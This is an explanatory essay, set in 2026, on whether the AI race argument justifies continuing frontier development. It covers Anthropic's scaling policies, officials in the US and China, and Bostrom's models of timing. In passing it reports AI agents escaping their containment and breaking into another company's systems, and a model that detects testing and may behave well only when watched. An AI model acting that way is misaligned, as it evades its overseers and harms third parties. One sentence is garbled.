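# Whether an AI race justifies continued development when no evidence would change the decision

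## The question and the ideas behind it

According to the race argument, one should keep developing a dangerous technology because a rival will develop it anyway. In artificial intelligence, a rival is any other company or state able to build comparable systems. Heads of AI companies use the argument to explain why they build something they call possibly catastrophic, and government officials use it to explain why they will not make those companies stop. The argument does not seem to depend on how dangerous the technology is, so someone who accepts it could learn that the danger was ten times worse than expected and still have the same reason to continue.

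The problem has come up in practice at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Early in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN that the industry should slow down. But he also warned that if it went too slowly "the wrong people" would be in charge of the technology, which would also make a bad outcome very likely, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, responded to the companies, "If you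 can't control it, then don't do it." He also gave an assurance that he himself does not want to stop, according to The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside* (2026).

If a developer believes that its technology may be catastrophic, but also that somebody worse will build it otherwise, what would it have to find out before it stopped? Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that anyone can build AI safely, but that leaves open which test result, accident or piece of research would end that belief. Joe Benton, who resigned from a safety team at Anthropic that same month, wrote that many safety researchers think their companies are trapped, because stopping would let less conscientious people take their place and continuing risks taking part in enormous harm. His statement appears in The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety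 measures* (2026).

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company building AI at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In late 2026 the American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For such a company, "stopping" means that it no longer develops more capable models, not that it switches off the ones people already use. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that governments could halt work on anything more powerful than ChatGPT tomorrow and ChatGPT's users would notice no difference.

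A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pacing does not mean an end to training new models. Companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin attributes the choice of the milder measure, despite the danger, to a collective fatalism in the industry. On this view, if people can invent a technology, someone eventually will, so an indefinite pause is impractical. That belief is already half of the race argument, and it shapes what people are willing to propose before anyone has looked at the evidence.

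A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It goes beyond a test score because someone has to explain why the score should reassure anybody. Rodriguez gives an example. When outside testers examined Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, they found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested. Its good behaviour might mean that it is safe, or only that it behaves well when watched, and a safety case would have to rule out the possibility that it behaves well only when watched. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that the company was pacing its progress, sometimes by not training a model at all, so that it could make "very confident safety cases", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

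Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, in its full form without any human involvement. People use the phrase for both the full form and the progress towards it, so they can seem to disagree when they don't. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark meant the full form when they wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that "we are not there yet". They reported that Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase, while humans were still better at choosing which problems to work on. Amodei was referring to the progress when he wrote in September that the process was starting to happen across the industry. Later that autumn METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited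 much of the gain to AI itself, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

Automated AI research matters here because it could make a pause set a company back further. Rodriguez reasons that a company that pauses for a month today loses about a month to its competitors. If a competitor's AI could do all of the research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, a one-month pause might put the company several months behind, and the gap would keep widening for as long as the pause lasted. Nobody knows whether this would happen, though she reports that many experts expect it.

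### The argument in steps

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, described the race argument in Time in 2023, in order to reject it. Some people worry, she wrote, that if "we" do not sprint forward then someone less responsible will, and that if a safer company pauses, the future may fall to a more reckless one. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning looks like this:

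1. If we stop, a rival will build the technology anyway.
2. If a rival builds it, the outcome will be no better than if we build it, and may be worse.
3. Therefore our stopping would not make the outcome better, and may make it worse.
4. We should stop only if our stopping would make the outcome better.
5. Therefore we should continue.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The word "anyway" doesn't specify when a rival would finish. It might be two months later or ten years later, and a ten-year delay could be very valuable. The argument also has two versions, one in which stopping is pointless because the outcome would be "no better", and another in which stopping does harm because the outcome would be "worse".

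Someone might think it would be worse for a rival to build AI first for two different reasons. The rival might be careless, and so more likely to lose control of what it builds. Or the rival might keep full control and use the technology for bad ends, which is why Amodei (2026) insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Better safety engineering in the rival's laboratories would ease the fear of carelessness but not the fear of bad ends.

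The claim that we should stop only if stopping improves the outcome is a moral principle, so no experiment on an AI model could confirm or refute it.

### The company race and the state race

"A rival" can mean the company across town or a foreign government, and the argument has different strengths in the two cases.

The companies are competing for commercial advantage. Rodriguez notes that every week one of them holds back, another can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back.

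The United States and China are competing for power, and officials describe the contest in absolute terms. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Trump said later that month that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. The Chinese government has shown no more enthusiasm for slowing down. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering" when reporters asked about the American calls for restraint.

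The race among American companies and the race with China also differ in how close the competitors are. In the WPXI report, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The remedies differ too, because a single American law could bind every American company, but no authority governs both Washington and Beijing.

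It is easy to confuse the race among American companies with the race between the United States and China. If Anthropic alone stopped tomorrow, the lead would most likely pass to another American company. Favaro and Clark similarly write that a pause by one laboratory would change the front-runner but accomplish little else. On Amodei's figures, the United States would lose the few months between its leader and its runner-up. Fear of the Chinese government is therefore a much better reason against a halt by all the American companies than against a halt by one. A company that cites China to explain why it cannot stop on its own should also explain why an American competitor's lead would not be enough.

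### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about danger concerns how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Some of it comes from expert opinion, which is relatively weak evidence. In Grace's 2022 survey, nearly half of about 550 researchers gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. Accidents are stronger evidence. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

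Evidence about a rival concerns what it would do if the other side stopped, and how soon. The evidence from China is mixed. At a forum in Hong Kong at the start of December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected the American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount". Yet the panellists also saw room to cooperate with Washington on safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. These remarks bear directly on the premise that a rival will build the technology anyway, though what advisers say at a conference is weak evidence of what a government would do.

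Evidence about relative safety concerns how much safer one developer is than another. Amodei's case for Anthropic relies on such evidence. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. Relative risk expresses the difference between developers as the chance that one's own AI causes catastrophe divided by the same chance for the rival's.

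An example shows why it helps to distinguish how dangerous a system is from how much safer it is than a rival's. Suppose our system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 2 in 1,000 chance. Suppose also that the rival is certain to build if we don't, and that only the system completed first matters. Continuing then halves the risk. If researchers found that both systems were 400 times more dangerous than anyone thought, the chances would be 40% and 80%, and continuing would still halve the risk. Someone who considers only the relative risk will therefore make the same choice in both cases.

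The same event can be read as evidence about how companies compare or about the danger they share. If the Hugging Face break-in came from sloppiness peculiar to OpenAI, it is evidence that OpenAI is less safe than its competitors, and it might strengthen their case for continuing development. Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the break-in that way, since similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. On his reading, it is mostly evidence of the shared danger and leaves the ratio of risk between companies roughly unchanged.

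### Two ways of being unmoved

A decision is evidence-insensitive if it would be the same whatever one learned about the danger. Other evidence could still change it. Bessent's stated reason for not pausing is a claim about China, and it would no longer apply if China verifiably paused. Anthropic's position in June was similar. Favaro and Clark expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could check. A developer who reasons like this may disregard new evidence about danger but still respond to evidence about its rivals.

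Trump, explaining in September why he did not want to cooperate much with China on AI, said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Bessent, meanwhile, feared falling behind. If being ahead and being at risk of losing the lead are both reasons to continue, it is hard to describe a state of the race in which the United States would slow down. The two men were answering somewhat different questions, so combining their remarks may be unfair to them as a summary of policy, but it does show what a decision closed to evidence about rivals would look like.

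Many people want to continue AI development for a reason unrelated to the race, which is that they think the danger is small or manageable. Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and Sacks thinks the companies can manage the risks. Evidence about the danger could in principle overturn these judgments.

Ignoring evidence of danger is not always a mistake. A patient who must have an operation and is choosing between two surgeons can reasonably ignore news that it is riskier than she thought, if it is riskier with both. The news matters only if she could go without the operation. For AI, the corresponding option is for nobody to build the technology, or for nobody to build it yet, and people disagree about whether that option exists.

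### Four positions

There are four main answers to the question. The first is that a developer or country should continue because its rivals will not stop, which is Bessent's view of the United States. The second is that a developer should continue if it is more careful than the rivals who would otherwise take its place, as Amodei believes Anthropic is. The third is that developers should stop if their rivals stop too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with extinction risk from AI, have proposed an international agreement to achieve this, led by the United States and China. The fourth is that a developer that finds its technology too dangerous should stop whatever its rivals do.

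## The case for continuing because rivals will not stop

Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause is only part of the case for continuing AI development regardless of the danger. In the full case, stopping looks like a mistake whatever China does. If the United States stopped and China continued, China would gain power that Americans could never win back. If China stopped too, everyone alive would lose, perhaps permanently, the medicine and wealth that superintelligence might have brought. American officials mostly argue from the rivalry, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes the fullest argument from the benefits.

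### What American officials said

Amodei's essay asking AI companies to slow down came out on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Trump had rejected the idea by the next day. "We're leading China in AI," he said, and he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, he wrote on Truth Social on Monday that China would benefit from American efforts to restrict AI, and that AI and data centres could become a larger engine of growth than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" he added. He saw no need for new rules because the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

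House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China if it had an AI moratorium, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. His remarks appear in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had earlier called slowing AI down an "impossible endeavor", though MeriTalk notes that he wants some "rules and guardrails".

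The White House set out this policy before the September quarrel, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had more than 90 federal measures for winning the race by speeding up innovation, building infrastructure and strengthening American leadership. 1news.az's *Белый дом* takes this description from a White House fact sheet of 29 September 2026, issued when Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". Trump and the heads of several large technology companies also signed an accord. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists its four commitments, none of which requires anyone to slow down: companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

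One signatory was Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, describes how Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage. Huang put the president on speakerphone, and the crowd heard him say, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress." Huang was evidently willing to let the crowd hear that message, but we can learn little from the call about his own reasons. Nvidia would have a commercial reason, since a slowdown would probably reduce its chip sales.

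### Whether the rival will go on

The officials treat it as known that China will keep developing AI, and they have some support. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Forlini that Xi Jinping sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power, and that China needs no American permission to speed up or slow down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that even a signed agreement could drive the work into covert programmes or towards states that refuse to join.

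Even if a rival would very likely continue, the size of the danger still matters to the decision. Suppose that only the United States and China can build the technology, that it carries a 40% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it, and that there is a 10% chance that China would stop if the United States did. An American halt would then cut the risk by four percentage points. If the technology carried a 1% risk, the same halt would cut it by only a tenth of a point. The size of the danger would be irrelevant only if there were no chance of the rival stopping, and forecasts about foreign governments are rarely good enough to establish that.

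### Power that cannot be won back

"Whoever wins AI, wins" does not explain why the loser could not catch up later, as it could with most technologies. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, points out that Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from the car, but Toyota later became just as important and every developed country now has cars. Trump's comparison of AI with oil and the internet is likewise a reason to want a large AI industry, but it gives no reason to think that a country that was not first would be shut out for good.

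A better reason to continue is that recursive self-improvement could widen a lead of a few months until nobody can close it. The blogger is sceptical of the most extreme version, in which a country with a six-month lead gains fusion power and starships overnight.

There is also a more modest version, which seems to me-too-late fears what the atomic bomb was to the Second World War.

The United States had the bomb to itself only briefly, but the same blog post acknowledges that this was long enough to win the war. A short lead can have permanent results if the leader uses it while it lasts. A state with a few months' lead in breaking into computer systems might use it to disable a rival's defences. This is probably the strongest form of the officials' claim, because it does not depend on speculative technology such as starships.

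### The price of delay

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argues that now may be the best chance anyone will ever have to build superintelligence. Wolajacy thinks two things drive AI progress: long-run improvement in computer chips, and growth in investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum, which would be hard to restart. Only better chips would then drive progress, so a pause meant to be short could last a very long time.

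Bostrom tries to put numbers on what delay costs. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If things go well, he supposes, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If things go badly, everybody dies at once. Call the probability of that x. Launching now then gives people a longer expected life than never launching if

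(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Most people who want a delay don't want it to last for ever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk that a launch kills everyone. Suppose that risk starts at 50% and each year of waiting removes a tenth of what remains, but about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. At first, waiting is clearly better. After 9.4 years, the risk has fallen to about 19%, the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about two percentage points, and launching becomes the better choice in the model. At this rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula gives the same 19% for any higher starting risk.

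The advice changes a good deal with what one values. These are the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk starts at 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | All future years count equally | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Discounted, but life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once |
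| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

Discounting has such a large effect because it reduces the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years count for about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk then drops from 97% to about 44%.

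Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Including them could reverse the result, since extinction would also prevent every life that might have come later. He showed in 2003 that when future generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk. People alive now may not want to take that risk either. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he fears AI will kill him before he is 65, and that he finds the case for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent.

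In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. They want it eventually, but think that rushing will kill everyone and destroy the benefits. This objection is stronger against wolajacy than against Bostrom, whose models allow for waiting. Wolajacy would have to answer that a pause can't be ended at will, because the money will have gone.

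That answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals will not stop. If China continues after an American halt, the cures should still arrive, unless China keeps them to itself. If an American halt would instead freeze AI investment everywhere for decades, China is not certain to continue. The United States would lose power by stopping alone, but the benefits would be lost mainly if everyone stopped, so the same halt cannot cause both losses in full.

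### How Beijing answers

The Global Times replied to Amodei's essay the day after it was published. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the editorial said his call to slow AI might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to negotiate a slowdown after first strangling Chinese development by banning sales of chips and chipmaking machinery, cracking down on Chinese companies that train models on the answers of American ones, and guarding American models against theft.

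The conflict of interest the newspaper described was real. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) confirms that the essay asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. A Chinese official reading the essay would have found requests for both mutual restraint and measures to hold China back.

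Three days after Trump's refusal, experts quoted by Qi in the Global Times said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China. The article cited Johnson and Bessent on the need to stay ahead. American officials can in turn cite the Global Times to show that China has no interest in slowing down. Each side thus gives the other its main argument for continuing, but neither has tested how the other would respond to real restraint.

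The two refusals are not quite the same. Trump called the danger a hoax, while the Global Times warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, which assumes that the risk is real. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, but NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* also quotes its objection to "confrontation and vicious competition". Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, though any agreement is "a long way" off. Beijing has clearly rejected a slowdown on Amodei's terms, but an editorial and a press briefing are not enough to show whether it would reject every other kind.

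### What evidence the holders would accept

Trump blamed the warnings on "very negative forces" and a "SICK conspiracy". More warnings will not persuade someone who takes them as a sign of hostility, though an accident might. He also said that his administration had stopped people in the industry from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he does accept evidence of particular misconduct. Similarly, the September accord requires companies to fix problems that auditors find. RedState complains that the accord doesn't say what the standards will be. The accord's four commitments also don't name any finding that would stop a company from training its next model.

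People who argue from benefits leave more room for evidence to change the decision. Wolajacy defends accepting a "moderate" existential risk, which implies that some higher risk would be too much. Bostrom is more explicit in a model where nobody knows at the outset whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Researchers run a new safety test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it doesn't. Such tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they can identify cases where the risk is very high. Bostrom adds that their value depends crucially on whether decision-makers will let the results change what they do.

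He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause, for months or perhaps a few years, before full deployment. So the most careful argument for speed includes a pause, which Trump's argument does not allow for.

### A lead without control

A country gains little from winning the AI race if it can't control what it has built. Astral Codex Ten argues that if AI is an ordinary technology, the race matters little because the runner-up can copy it, but that if AI improves itself so fast that being first decides everything, the winner has no time to correct its mistakes and will probably lose control. The risk looks high even if AI doesn't improve that suddenly. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, estimates that the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could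 (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

The best reply is that an uncontrolled Chinese system would be just as deadly to Americans as an uncontrolled American one. If somebody is going to build it anyway, an American halt saves nobody, while continuing leaves some chance that the leader will learn to control it. The country or company in front can also pause to take extra precautions and start again when a competitor catches up, an option that whoever is in second place doesn't have. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive.

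I think this reply works only for someone who means to spend the lead.

 

Christiano's coin flip applies to building as fast as possible, so racing harder to get ahead may raise the risk that the lead is supposed to reduce. A lead of a few months also allows only a few months of precautions, and it could be lost during a pause. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Christiano warns that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that it would leak. Better security would help with that. But Trump gave America's lead as his reason for refusing to slow down, and a government that will not slow down because it is ahead has no plan for using the lead to make the technology safe.

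## The case for continuing as the more careful developer

Anthropic argues that it should stay at the frontier because it is more careful than its rivals and would give up some of its lead for safety. This argument is more modest than Bessent's. A careless developer could not use it to justify continuing, and it would fail if Anthropic were no safer than the company that would replace it.

### The race to the top

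Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", by which he means getting competitors to copy good practices, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When a few job candidates choose Anthropic because of a precaution it takes, he asks each of them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the precaution. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques for others to adopt, and risk analyses meant to help the public oversee the industry.

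This influence on competitors has to do most of the work in the argument. It is easy to imagine a careful developer's system replacing a careless one, but Anthropic's models exist alongside OpenAI's and Google's, not instead of them. Suppose a rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the careful developer's has a 10% chance, and the two are independent. If only the rival builds, the risk is 20%. If both build, it is

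1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%.

The careful developer has made the world more dangerous, even though it poses half the risk its rival does. To offset the risk it adds, its example would have to bring the rival's risk down from 20% to about 11%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out Amodei's hope that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against badly built AI. But they illustrate why being safer than a rival isn't enough when the rival keeps building too.

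Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's progress makes its competitors move faster, everyone has less time for safety work, and its good example has to achieve more to make up for that. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. That estimate measures Anthropic's own speed, but the success of the race to the top depends on how much Anthropic's progress speeds up its competitors, which is harder to measure.

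The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and drawing competitors into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company that isn't in the lead can still push others to improve, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep some of its influence.

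People at Anthropic do not always talk as if that were possible. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the company commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic has also given investors a commercial reason for leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The founders' letter to investors did acknowledge that safe development may require slowing the growth of capabilities, as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports. Because safety and profit both give Anthropic a reason to be first, an outsider can't tell which one motivates its efforts to lead.

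### What Amodei would stop for

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He qualified the last reason in brackets, writing that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

So Amodei does not hold that Anthropic should continue whatever it learns. But the belief that would have to change is the very modest one that safe AI is possible. A developer could think that its next model had a 30% chance of causing a disaster and still believe that AI could be made safe given another ten years. A failed safety test is evidence about the model, and perhaps about its training methods, but it hardly proves that nobody could ever do better. To give up the belief, Amodei would need something like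 years of failed attempts at alignment, or a general result that the known approaches cannot work. A more useful condition would concern whether Anthropic can build the next model safely in the time it has.

The proviso also departs from the race argument, though Amodei doesn't remark on this. If nobody can build AI safely, an authoritarian state could still build it unsafely, and a halt at Anthropic would not prevent that. Someone who thought Anthropic should stop only if stopping improves the outcome would see no reason to halt. Amodei says he would halt anyway. Either he expects the halt to persuade others, or he thinks there are some things a company shouldn't build even if a rival will.

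### From a pledge to pause to a plan

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy was much firmer than Amodei's proviso. It defined capability levels and the safeguards that each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

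In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the pledge, describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. By then, however, the exception had become broader and no longer required a competitor to be a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

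Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

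These are good reasons to think the old policy would have been painful to keep, but weaker reasons to drop it. When Anthropic wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards, so the policy still worked inside the company despite the ambiguity. The ambiguity did weaken the case for asking other companies and governments to act. If nobody could build the required safeguards, the 2023 pledge already called for a pause.

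Anthropic makes a collective action argument for the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Society cares about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others moved ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that the result "could" be a less safe world. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

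In this version of the race argument, stopping does harm. The premise that others would continue is not enough to show this, because they might continue at the same speed and with the same protections if Anthropic paused. The harm has to come from losing Anthropic's research and example, so the argument for the new policy is only as strong as the argument for the race to the top.

Since February, Anthropic has separated the safety measures it plans to take whatever others do from more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and it says this was also true under version 3.0 of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July,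 goes a little further and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no rule requires it.

### When Appendix A requires delay

The remaining duties to delay are in Appendix A of the policy. They are competitor-contingent, meaning Anthropic promises to take a measure only if other developers are in a certain position. Most of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI itself.

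| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What Appendix A commits it to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
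| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor has a highly capable model or will soon have one | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's own table omits the last row because the company makes no promise about that case, which is the one the race argument is about. Anthropic has promised to wait when it would lose little by waiting, either because nobody is close behind or because the others are being careful too. When a reckless competitor is close, it may still choose to stop, but it hasn't promised to, however dangerous its own model looks.

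Uncertainty also counts against delay. Anthropic is bound to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. It warns that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies, and would then use its best judgment. AI companies guard their plans closely, so such uncertainty is likely to be normal.

A recent finding makes the wording of the first commitment important. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, the company said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, and that the filing doesn't identify the future models or say when they will come. If one of them is imminent,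 half of the condition for the first commitment is satisfied. The other half is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On any ordinary reading of "soon", then, Anthropic probably has no duty to wait. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

The policy limits how the company may use the race argument. If the risk from the whole industry is high, and Anthropic justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must explain in a public risk report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn people and encourage regulation. Where that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, must approve it along with the chief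 executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also says that it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. The company therefore has to share evidence of danger with the board and the public, with some redactions, even when that evidence doesn't require it to stop.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic counts this as a success of the "race to the top". Both companies have since changed their frameworks so that they can take competitors' behaviour into account.

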